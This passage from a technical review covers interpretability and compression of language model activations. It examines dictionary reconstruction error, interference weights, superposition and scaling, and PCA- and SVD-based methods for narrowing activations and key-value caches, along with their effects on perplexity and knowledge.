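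Engels and colleagues also replaced the encoder with an optimization procedure that picks the latents separately for each input. This explained more variance but reduced the unpredictable error only slightly, so most of that error would remain even with a better encoder for the same dictionary.

Shrinkage is easier to explain. Suppose one feature is active with value x, and its latent z has the correct unit-length direction. An autoencoder that penalizes the sum of its latents minimizes

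$$(x - z)^2 + \lambda z,$$

which gives z = x − λ/2 when x is above λ/2. Every active feature then reads too low by the same amount. TopK and JumpReLU avoid this particular penalty. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found almost no shrinkage in the Gemma Scope dictionaries, the predecessors of Gemma Scope 2, or in its own dictionaries for specialized text. Engels and colleagues likewise found that shrinkage doesn't explain most of the predictable error.

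Some features don't fit a single direction. Language models can represent days of the week as points on a circle, for instance, which an autoencoder has to approximate with several directions. With one active latent, about 5 percent of the circle's variance remains unexplained when the autoencoder uses eight evenly spaced directions, and 1.3 percent when it uses sixteen. A wider dictionary can therefore make the error small, but only by splitting one two-dimensional feature into many latents.

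Errors also build up when transcoders replace several layers, because a later layer's input depends on the earlier replacements. Shi and colleagues review a 2025 study of this effect in an 18-layer model by Ameisen and colleagues, who represented each transcoder's error as a separate node in a graph of the computation. They then measured how much of the influence from input to output avoided those error nodes. When each layer had its own transcoder, 37 percent of the influence avoided them. With a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents can write to all later layers, 61 percent did.

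Most of the improvement seems to come from shorter paths. The average path length fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3, while the scores for single steps were similar, at 0.78 and 0.80. If those scores are the probabilities that each step avoids an error node, the predicted shares are 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 and 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60, close to the measured ones. So even a modest error per layer can affect most of the explanation in a deep network.

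### How large the errors are

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained fraction of variance as

$$0.186 + 2.708\,w^{-0.317},$$

where w is the number of latents and about 60 are active. This gives 31 percent for a dictionary with 16,000 latents and 22 percent for one with a million. The constant suggests that nearly 19 percent would remain at any width, but that is an extrapolation.

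The error also depends on the training text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* reports that dictionaries trained on one specialized domain explained about 15 to 20 percent more variance than the general Gemma Scope dictionaries at every sparsity tested. A general dictionary has to divide its latents among many subjects, so it probably leaves out features that are common in one subject but rare overall.

The other common test runs the model with â in place of a and measures how much worse its predictions get. Researchers often report the loss recovered,

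$$\frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{replaced}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

where "removed" usually means setting the activations to zero. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports values from 0.982 to 0.997 for a set of dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 2B. Training on 500 million tokens instead of 5 million raised the score only from 0.995 to 0.997.

The best of these high scores came from a dictionary with about 1,900 active latents for a residual stream with 2,304 dimensions, so it is hardly sparser than the uninformative dictionary with two latents per coordinate. The score also depends on how badly the model does without the activations. If setting them to zero adds 10 nats to the loss (a nat is about 1.44 bits), a score of 0.997 means an added loss of 0.03 nats. Replacing the activations with their mean instead would give a different score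 for the same dictionary.

### Why variance and loss disagree

Squared error, like PCA, favors directions with high variance, whether or not later layers use them. In one dictionary that Shi and colleagues discuss, 593 latents described the direction with the most variance, although changing that direction had almost no effect beyond the first position in the text. An autoencoder trained to preserve the model's output used only two latents for the same direction.

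A component that accounts for little of the variance can also have a large effect on a model's output. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), whose results Shi and colleagues summarize, looked for directions that influence a model's future word choices. A sparse combination of these directions accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance in a typical concept's vector. Swapping this component for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, while swapping the rest of the vector did so in 5 percent. The tests used proprietary models and nobody appears to have replicated them, so the percentages may differ for other models.

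A dictionary that leaves 20 percent of the variance unexplained doesn't necessarily miss 20 percent of what the model does. A dictionary that adds little to the loss may still miss some computations, since the average can hide rare failures. For the dictionaries that Engels and colleagues tested, the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error each raised the loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the unpredictable part is not harmless noise.

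### Interference weights

Suppose we did know the feature directions and wanted to find out how one layer's features affect the next. If the intended connections are the entries of M, the small network holds the compressed weight matrix T = C′MD. Decompressing it gives

$$D'TC = D'C'MDC = R'MR,$$

where R′ = D′C′ is the read-back matrix for the next layer. We would see M mixed with interference on both sides. Two features with no intended connection can therefore appear to have one. Researchers call each entry of the decompressed matrix a virtual weight, and call the unwanted ones interference weights.

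In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied these weights using the 2022 toy autoencoder. They treated it as a layer that should copy its features, so the ideal weights form the identity matrix, while the observed weights form R = CᵀC. They considered two definitions of an interference weight. The first is the difference between an observed weight and its ideal value. The second classifies a weight as interference if removing it does not increase the loss.

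With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the limited rank forces a typical overlap between features of at least about 0.2. When Olah and colleagues trained a second network from a different random start, the real weights were positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder version, the network had to apply a random matrix to 128 features in 16 dimensions. Some interference weights were as large as some real ones, so ignoring small weights could not separate the two.

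Olah and colleagues also tried ways to recognize real weights that need less computation, such as measuring a weight's average effect or how often it has any effect. These methods looked promising when judged by how much useful effect they preserved. The researchers ask readers to treat all of this as preliminary, with low confidence.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a trained one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 latents, then wrote out about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and outputs. They kept the transcoder's error as a separate term, so the expanded model gave the same predictions as the original.

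They measured two properties of each weight. Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Effectiveness is an estimate of how much the weight changes the output probabilities in either direction. For a weight w that adds to the score of one output token, it is

$$\tfrac12 w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2 p(1-p)\big],$$

where s is the activity at the weight's source and p is the probability of the token. A large weight can have almost no effect if other parts of the model always keep p close to zero.

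One such weight connects the token "IN" to "utions". It is the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. It was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", and its small effect made the predictions worse. Both ends of the weight are tokens, so one can identify it as an interference weight without relying on a dictionary.

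Across the model, the most effective weights were helpful, but helpful and harmful ones were mixed together at moderate effectiveness. Turner and colleagues removed weights in order, starting with the least effective:

| Virtual weights kept | Approximate number | Added loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 55 percent | 182 million | 0.00015 |
| 30 percent | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15 percent | 50 million | 0.070 |

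The model can do without most of its virtual weights. But 15 percent of them is still about 17 times the number of parameters in the original transformer, and keeping only 1 percent badly damaged performance. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, nearly half were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues conclude that a better scoring method probably wouldn't make this model sparse, though a different choice of features might.

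The sample also gives a rough estimate of how much interference increases the model's loss. If we scale it up to all 331 million weights and assume that their effects add, the harmful weights would increase the loss by about 0.5 nats per token and the helpful ones would reduce it by about 6.1. The net reduction of 5.7 is fairly close to the 4.9 nats by which the model beats random guessing. But a few large weights can dominate these totals and the effects don't really add, so 0.5 nats is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

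### Counting effective features

Bereska and colleagues tried to measure how much superposition a trained layer contains, using the entropy-based count F from their Tracr experiments. To check this count, they trained 100 toy networks that compress 20 features into 5 neurons, then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. The count from the autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with the count from the toy networks' known weights.

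They then applied it to Pythia-70M, a small language model with 512 dimensions. For its second MLP layer, they report about 5,600 effective features in the text but 10,000 in the figure caption, which is about 11 or 20 per dimension.

F measures how evenly the autoencoder spreads its activity over its latents, so either number would mean a lot of superposition only if the latents were the model's features. If sixteen latents approximate a single circular feature and are used equally often, F is 16 in a two-dimensional space. The dictionary with two latents per coordinate could likewise give F = 2n without any superposition.

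In one test, F kept growing with dictionary size when the sparsity penalty was too weak, but leveled off with a stronger penalty. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using F to compare networks under the same settings rather than treating it as a literal number of features. The measure also assumes that features are directions and contribute independently.

### Loss against width

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) study how the loss changes with width, without using dictionaries. They modify the 2022 toy autoencoder by giving the features different frequencies, and they vary the weight decay during training to control how many features the model represents.

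With little superposition, the loss comes from features that the network does not represent. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/n^{α−1}, where n is the number of dimensions. With strong superposition, the network represents every feature and the loss comes from their overlaps. Squared overlaps are about 1/n, so the loss falls roughly as 1/n unless the frequencies are very uneven.

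To apply this to language models, Liu and colleagues treat each token in the vocabulary as a feature. Its direction is its row in the final matrix, which turns the residual stream into a score for each token. For the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the mean squared overlap between these rows was roughly proportional to 1/n. They also fitted the loss as

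$$L = \frac{A}{n^{\beta}} + L_\infty,$$

where the constant L∞ depends on the model family and test data. The fitted exponent β was 0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width therefore removes about 47 percent of the part of the loss that depends on width, compared with 50 percent if β were exactly 1.

The fit is consistent with superposition but isn't strong evidence that superposition causes the loss to fall this way, because wider models in these families are usually deeper and have many more parameters. Liu and colleagues argue that the loss due to limited depth should fall at a similar rate, but they don't know the actual form of that loss. The overlaps are also less informative than they look, because random directions have a mean squared overlap of 1/n too.

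If we treat tokens as features, we know what the features are, and the final matrix is a real decompression map whose outputs have clear meanings. But a model may represent many concepts that aren't tokens, and the rows for tokens don't show how earlier layers store or read those concepts. The measurement therefore gives little information about the total number of features or about C inside the network.

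### A good score with the wrong features

A dictionary's error measures how well one pair of maps, Ĉ and D̂, describes the activations at a given width and sparsity. Even a low error doesn't show that Ĉ contains the model's own feature directions, or that the next layer reads the features with a map similar to D̂.

If the features "starts with S" and "is the word short" are perpendicular, and the second never occurs without the first, the correct dictionary uses two latents for the word "short". Another dictionary uses a single latent for that word, whose direction is the sum of the two feature directions, and turns off the general S latent whenever this one is active. This second dictionary reconstructs every activation equally well with fewer active latents, so training for sparsity favors it. Shi and colleagues describe a case like this in Gemma 2 2B, where a latent for words beginning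 with S stays off for "short" and a more specific latent carries the information.

Tests with known features confirm that an autoencoder can explain much of the variance in its data without recovering most of the true features. In a synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), which Shi and colleagues review, two kinds of autoencoder explained about 67 percent of the variance. However, only three of the 3,200 true directions in the 100-dimensional space had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

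*Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a transformer in which each MLP output is a sparse sum of vectors from a known list of 8,192. The autoencoders also had 8,192 latents, so they could have represented the list perfectly, but the best matches between learned and true directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.37 to 0.47. Transcoders did better than the autoencoders on every measure in every setting, even though they don't take the MLP output they predict as input.

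Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language model activations while keeping either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values. These controls scored 0.87 on a test of whether written descriptions predict when latents are active, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On detecting a concept from one latent, the controls scored 0.69 and the fully trained autoencoders 0.72. Because the gaps are small, good scores on these tests are weak evidence that the learned directions are right. The results don't show that dictionary learning achieves nothing, since the rest of each control was still trained.

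Trained dictionaries clearly outperform random baselines on some tests. In a GPT-2 task where changing a few latents had to reproduce the effect of a different prompt, a dictionary with frozen random directions did much worse than trained ones. In a model that plays chess, the best dictionaries scored 0.48 at identifying known properties of the board, compared with 0.11 for dictionaries trained on a random network. Linear probes on the same activations scored 0.98, so the dictionaries captured some information about the board but missed much of what a linear map could read.

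## How far can language model activations be narrowed in practice?

Engineers compress a language model so that it uses less memory and arithmetic while still predicting well. They judge the result by its loss and test scores, so they don't need to know the model's features. Most of their methods for narrowing activations are forms of PCA, which keeps some directions and drops the rest.

### Keeping the leading directions

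Suppose that an activation vector a has n dimensions and we want to keep only r of them:

1. Run the model on sample text, called calibration data, and record a at every position.
2. Calculate the matrix K, the average of aaᵀ, and sort its eigenvectors q₁, …, qₙ by their eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λₙ.
3. Use the first r eigenvectors as the rows of a matrix P. The narrow activation is Pa, and PᵀPa is the reconstruction.
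4. Fold the projection into the neighboring weights. If one layer calculates a = Vz and the next calculates Wa, replace V with PV and W with WPᵀ.

The finished network never forms the n-dimensional vector. The reconstruction misses only the components of a along the dropped eigenvectors, so the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|a - P^{\top}Pa\|^2 = \sum_{i>r} \mathbb{E}\,(q_i \cdot a)^2 = \sum_{i>r} \lambda_i.$$

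No other linear map of rank r has a lower average error. When the activations have mean zero, K is their covariance matrix and each eigenvalue is the variance along one direction. For example, if the variances are 6, 3, 0.9 and 0.1, keeping the two directions with the largest variance gives an error of 1, a tenth of the total variance.

How well activations can be compressed by dropping dimensions depends on how unequal the eigenvalues of their covariance are. If a = Cx, where C is a tight frame and the features in x are uncorrelated with mean zero and equal variance, then all the eigenvalues are equal, so dropping any tenth of the dimensions loses a tenth of the variance.

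### Deleting directions from the residual stream

Transformers normalize the residual stream before each attention or MLP layer reads it, and this nonlinear step would normally prevent the folding in step 4. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) shows that folding is still possible because the usual normalization divides a vector by its length, which a rotation doesn't change. Rotating before the normalization therefore gives the same result as rotating after it, so one can rotate the stream onto its principal directions without changing the model's output. Only deleting the last coordinates introduces error.

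The leading directions differ between layers, so each layer gets its own rotation. The residual stream then needs an extra matrix to convert from one rotation to the next, and this matrix can't be merged into the existing weights. These extra matrices add parameters, which is partly why deleting 30 percent of the dimensions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model removes only about 26 percent of its parameters.

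Ashkboos and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on Wikipedia text from the WikiText-2 dataset. Llama-2 and OPT are both model families from Meta:

| Dimensions deleted | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B | OPT 66B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 3.32 | 9.33 |
| 10 percent | 5.89 | 3.69 | 9.43 |
| 20 percent | 6.64 | 4.25 | 9.57 |
| 30 percent | 8.12 | 5.05 | 9.85 |

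Deleting 30 percent of the activation dimensions adds about 0.40 nats to the loss of Llama-2 7B and 0.42 to that of Llama-2 70B, but only 0.05 for OPT 66B. Larger OPT models compress better, as Ashkboos and colleagues say of larger models in general, but the added loss shows no such trend in Llama-2.

OPT 66B kept 99 percent of its average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests after a quarter of its activation dimensions were deleted, and Llama-2 70B kept 96 percent. Llama-2 70B then needed three A100 processors instead of four. Its time per token fell from 125 to 110 milliseconds, and because it used fewer processors, total processor time per token fell by a third.

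Slicing degrades some newer models much more. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) found in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* that slicing 10 percent raised the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B from 7.1 to 19.0, that of Qwen3 8B to about 36,000, and that of Gemma 2 9B to about 160 billion.

A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, about 256,000 for Gemma 2. A result so much worse than this suggests that the method doesn't fit the architecture, not that Gemma 2 needs every direction. Gemma 2 also normalizes each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, and the learned scales in that step don't commute with a rotation.

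### Factoring the weight matrices

The other main approach leaves the residual stream at full width and narrows the activations inside each matrix multiplication. It replaces an n-by-n weight matrix W with the product of two thinner matrices, one that compresses the input to r numbers and one that expands them again. The two matrices have 2nr parameters, so they save space only if r is less than half of n. With n = 4,096, removing 20 percent of the parameters means keeping only 1,638 dimensions, or 40 percent. Slicing removes the same share of W's parameters while keeping 80 percent of the dimensions.

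The standard way to factor a matrix W is singular value decomposition (SVD). Keeping the r largest singular values gives the rank-r matrix closest to W, but without accounting for the activations W will receive. Suppose W multiplies one coordinate by 1 and another by 3, and their variances are 100 and 1. SVD keeps the second coordinate because 3 is larger than 1, which gives an output error of 100. Keeping the first would give an error of only 9.

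Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SVD-LLM*, correct this with a step called whitening. Let the columns of A be the calibration activations, and let S be a square matrix with SSᵀ = AAᵀ. Then

$$\|WA - W'A\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big((W-W')AA^{\top}(W-W')^{\top}\big) = \|WS - W'S\|^2.$$

The best choice of W′S is therefore WS with its smallest singular values removed, and multiplying by S⁻¹ gives W′. The squared error is the sum of the squares of the removed singular values.

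These squares are also the eigenvalues of WAAᵀWᵀ, which describes the layer's outputs. Whitening is therefore PCA applied to the outputs, with the projection folded back into W. It uses no dimensions for input directions that don't affect the outputs. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) starts from the same derivation and adds a correction to compensate for the removed singular values.

When Wang and colleagues removed 20 percent of the parameters of LLaMA-7B, an older Meta model, plain SVD raised its perplexity from 5.68 to about 20,000, while SVD with whitening raised it only to 7.94. The compressed model generated text at most 1.2 times as fast as the original on a GPU, or 1.7 times as fast with 40 percent removed. Quantizing the original model's weights from the usual 16 bits to 4 saved much more memory and raised perplexity only to 6.21.

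### Choosing what to keep

Whitening treats all output errors of the same size as equally bad and is usually applied at the same rate to every matrix. Thoma, Groezinger and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search*, change both. Their factorization minimizes

$$\|G^{1/2}(W - W')S\|^2,$$

where G is the average of δδᵀ and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Errors in directions that affect the loss more therefore count for more. If G is the identity, this is ordinary whitening. With 30 percent of the parameters removed from every matrix, it gave Llama 3 8B a perplexity of 16.2, compared with 34.6 for SVD-LLM.

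They also give each matrix its own rank. The obvious method, choosing the ranks that discard the least weighted variance in total, made Llama 3 8B much worse than shrinking every matrix equally did. With 40 percent of the parameters removed, its perplexity was 65.7 with this method and 34.0 with equal shrinking.

Scaling the estimates according to how much compressing each matrix changed the model's predictions reduced the perplexity to 27.6. Errors in early layers can grow as they pass through the network, and adding an extra penalty for them reduced the perplexity to 16.1. *SVD-LLM V2* (2025) redistributes ranks within groups of similar matrices according to their output error, but in Thoma and colleagues' tests this was hardly better than shrinking every matrix equally.

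The full method gives a good picture of what was possible in 2026 without retraining the weights. Accuracy is the average over six multiple-choice tests, and the percentages exclude the matrix that produces the final token scores:

| Parameters removed | Llama 3 8B: WikiText-2 / C4 perplexity | Accuracy | Qwen3 8B: WikiText-2 / C4 perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 / 9.5 | 63% | 9.7 / 15.5 | 62% |
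| 10 percent | 6.5 / 10.9 | 62% | 9.8 / 16.0 | 63% |
| 20 percent | 8.0 / 16.9 | 57% | 10.3 / 17.9 | 59% |
| 30 percent | 10.7 / 33.7 | 50% | 11.7 / 28.1 | 53% |
| 40 percent | 16.1 / 63.8 | 44% | 15.1 / 54.4 | 46% |

Narrowing the activations by 10 percent lowers test scores only slightly, but narrowing them by 40 percent lowers scores severely. Random guessing would score about 33 percent on these tests, so Llama 3 8B loses nearly two thirds of its advantage over guessing when its activations are narrowed by 40 percent.

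The calibration data came from WikiText-2, and loss rises more on C4, a collection of general web text. Removing 20 percent from Llama 3 8B adds 0.27 nats to its loss on WikiText-2 and 0.58 on C4. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect in LLaMA-7B, where calibrating on C4 instead of WikiText-2 lowered perplexity on C4 from 15.8 to 13.8 but raised it on WikiText-2 from 7.9 to 8.6.

### How error passes between layers

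Once the early layers have been compressed, later layers no longer receive the activations used to calibrate them. Sinha and Fleuret (2026), in *AA-SVD*, compare four ways to fit a layer. Here A holds the original activations and A′ holds those that reach the layer after the earlier ones have changed. The last two columns give the perplexity of LLaMA-7B with 20 percent of its parameters removed:

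| What the compressed layer should match | Each matrix fitted separately | After joint refinement |
|---|---|---|
| The weights: W′ ≈ W | about 20,000 | 7.35 |
| Original outputs from original inputs: W′A ≈ WA | 7.89 | 6.89 |
| W's outputs from the changed inputs: W′A′ ≈ WA′ | 8.22 | 7.28 |
| Original outputs from the changed inputs: W′A′ ≈ WA | 7.68 | 7.08 |

The last method does best when each matrix is fitted separately, because it accounts for the changed inputs while still approximating the original outputs. But refinement matters more than the choice among the last three methods. It uses gradient descent to train all the thin matrices in one transformer block (an attention layer and the MLP layer after it) together, so that the block's output matches the original. Errors in one matrix can then offset errors in another. Refinement needs only 256 text samples and can make even the factorization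 that ignored the activations usable.

Sinha and Fleuret also tracked the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the original and compressed activations. With plain SVD, the distance was close to 1 after the first few layers, so almost nothing of the original direction remained. With SVD-LLM, it kept growing with depth, but with refinement it leveled off at around 0.10 to 0.15. The refinement trained each block to reduce the errors it received, so this plateau doesn't show that the model has its own error correction layers.

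When the model had to fit in 7 gigabytes of memory, refinement gave LLaMA-7B a perplexity of 8.4, compared with 27.4 for SliceGPT. But with 40 percent of Llama-2 7B removed, the two methods averaged 52 and 51 percent accuracy on five multiple-choice tests. The SliceGPT figures came from other papers, so the setups may have differed.

Further training helps most after severe compression. Wang and colleagues trained compressed versions of LLaMA-7B with LoRA, which learns small low-rank corrections to the weights. This lowered perplexity from 7.9 to 7.8 at 20 percent compression and from 42 to 18 at 60 percent.

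Some of this recovery may come from adapting the model to the tests rather than restoring what it lost. Ashkboos and colleagues got much better accuracy when they fine-tuned sliced models on instructions and answers than on Wikipedia text, which they attribute to the instruction data's similarity to the tests.

### Storing attention keys and values

Low-rank compression can narrow activations much more when a model is trained with it from the start. The best-known example is multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek uses in its models.

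As a language model generates text, each attention head stores two vectors for every earlier token. One is a key, which determines how much attention the token gets, and the other is a value, which holds the information to copy. This cache grows with the length of the text. In the design that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes, each layer instead compresses the activation a into one short vector

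$$c = Pa, \qquad \text{keys} = U_K\,c, \qquad \text{values} = U_V\,c,$$

and stores c. Here P is a learned compression map, and U_K and U_V are learned decompression maps. As *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains, the cache then needs only the length of c per token and layer, instead of twice the number of heads times the size of each head. For 128 heads of size 128, that standard cache would be 32,768 numbers. A vector c with 512 numbers, plus 64 for the position information described below, would be 57 times smaller.

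The model doesn't have to rebuild the keys. The attention score is the dot product of a key with a query, which the current token's activation b produces through a matrix W_Q. *Tensor Product Attention Is All You Need* (2025) shows that one can write the score as

$$(W_Q b)^{\top}(U_K c) = b^{\top}\big(W_Q^{\top}U_K\big)\,c,$$

so the matrix in parentheses can be calculated in advance. This would fail with rotary position embedding, a common way to encode word order, because it rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. The rotation would sit between W_Q and U_K and change with every pair of positions. DeepSeek's design therefore leaves these keys unrotated and stores a small extra key for position.

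The model is trained with the bottleneck in place from the start, so there are no original keys and values to approximate and no discarded variance. The DeepSeek report says that performance is comparable to standard attention, but this does not mean that an existing model could lose the same number of dimensions with similar results.

Converting an existing model requires fitting the maps after training. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) first removes the rotary embedding from some of the key dimensions, then applies SVD to the key and value weights. Factoring these weights together worked better than factoring them separately, presumably because keys and values depend on some of the same directions.

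Many newer models already have a smaller cache because several query heads share each key and value. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads but only 4 key-value heads of size 128, so it stores 1,024 numbers per token and layer instead of 7,168. *TransMLA* (2025) rewrites this model in DeepSeek's form while keeping the cache the same size. At first, the decompression map copies each key to the query heads that share it, but training can then make the copies differ, so the model is more flexible.

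Shrinking a converted cache requires handling the rotary embedding, which rotates different pairs of coordinates at different frequencies. *GQLA* (2026) describes a later version of TransMLA that aligns the rotations of different heads and applies PCA within each frequency band.

### What variance misses

The methods that fit maps afterwards choose directions by their average effect on the calibration data, so they can undervalue rare features. Suppose that a feature has value 5 on one input in 1,000 and is otherwise 0, and that its direction is at right angles to everything else in the activations. Its variance is about 25/1,000, or 0.025. If the activations have 100 dimensions and a total variance of 10, the average direction has a variance of 0.1, so PCA may well remove the feature's direction.

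Deleting the feature adds only 0.025 to the mean squared error. But when the feature is active, the error is 5, which is larger than the typical length of an activation vector (√10, or about 3.2). If the feature matters only on those inputs, the average loss may hardly change.

A superposed code could keep the rare feature by also writing it along the weakest direction PCA keeps. If that direction has a variance of 0.03, the value along it normally has a standard deviation of about 0.17. It jumps by 5 when the rare feature is active, so a cutoff at 2.5 detects the feature almost perfectly. However, the rare feature interferes with anything else that uses the direction, causing an error of 5 on one input in 1,000 unless a later layer subtracts the rare feature.

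The improvement comes from the cutoff. No linear read-back could match it, because PCA already has the lowest squared error of any linear method. The standard methods only fold linear maps into existing weights, so a later layer would probably need retraining to apply a cutoff in the right place.

Weighting errors by their effect on the loss helps only partly. The method of Thoma and colleagues averages the activations and the gradients separately, so it can miss that a rare feature and a large gradient occur together. Suppose the loss is sensitive to some output direction only when our feature is active, with a squared gradient of 1. The average of the product of the squared feature value and the squared gradient is 0.025, but the product of their averages is 0.025 × 0.001, a thousand times smaller.

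The amount of calibration data also matters, because a small sample can miss rare features. Thoma and colleagues use 256 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 524,000 tokens. A feature active on one token in 1,000 would appear about 500 times in that sample, but a feature active on one token in a million would have a 59 percent chance of not appearing at all.

Some engineers have replaced the single subspace with a dictionary, which is closer to a superposed code. In a low-rank factorization, all the columns of the new weight matrix lie in the same r-dimensional space. *CoSpaDi* (2025) instead builds each column from a few vectors in a dictionary, and different columns can use different vectors. The dictionary can contain more vectors than the space has dimensions, as *COMPOT* (2026) explains. But the sparsity is in the weights, which are the same for every input, whereas a sparse autoencoder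 picks a different small set of directions for each activation.

### Effects on features, rare knowledge and safety

Few studies appear to test directly how low-rank compression changes a language model's features, rare knowledge or safety behavior. The PCA comparison on the compiled letter-counting network tests features directly, but that network has only 14 dimensions. Most of the evidence on knowledge and behavior comes from studies of quantization and pruning.

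Wu and colleagues tested whether compression makes models lose obscure facts first. They sorted questions into three groups by how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page and compared each group's accuracy before and after compression. They left SliceGPT out of these tests because it had collapsed on two of their three models.

Models usually kept a larger share of their accuracy on obscure subjects than on popular ones, contrary to what the rare-feature example might suggest. This was true for 104 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting on the main benchmark and 82 of 105 on a second one. Absolute accuracy usually remained higher on popular subjects.

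One possible reason is that a model can guess some answers about obscure subjects, such as a person's nationality from their name. Rare facts also may not have their own rare directions. A model could store an obscure fact using common features, and PCA would then not be especially likely to delete it.

By contrast, *ACE-Compression* (2026) reports that sparse compression damaged specialized knowledge about particular characters and people more than broad academic knowledge, with a smaller gap under quantization. However, the two kinds of knowledge were tested on different benchmarks, so differences in the questions could explain part of the gap.

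Average scores can also hide changes in behavior. When Wu and colleagues quantized Llama 3.1 8B to 3 bits, its preference for gender stereotypes rose by about 6 percentage points on sentences with male pronouns and fell by about 4 on those with female pronouns, so the overall score barely changed. Even mild compression made 22 to 35 percent of the previously correct answers on their main knowledge benchmark wrong.

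*Compress to Impress* (2025) credits Sharma and colleagues with first showing that reducing the rank of selected weight matrices can improve a model's accuracy on some tasks. It suggests that the discarded components often act as noise.

*Swift-SVD* (2026) reports that the average accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 42 to 59 percent after compression, and suggests that compression may have acted as mild regularization. But 42 percent is surprisingly low for an uncompressed model of that size, so a problem with the baseline test seems at least as likely.
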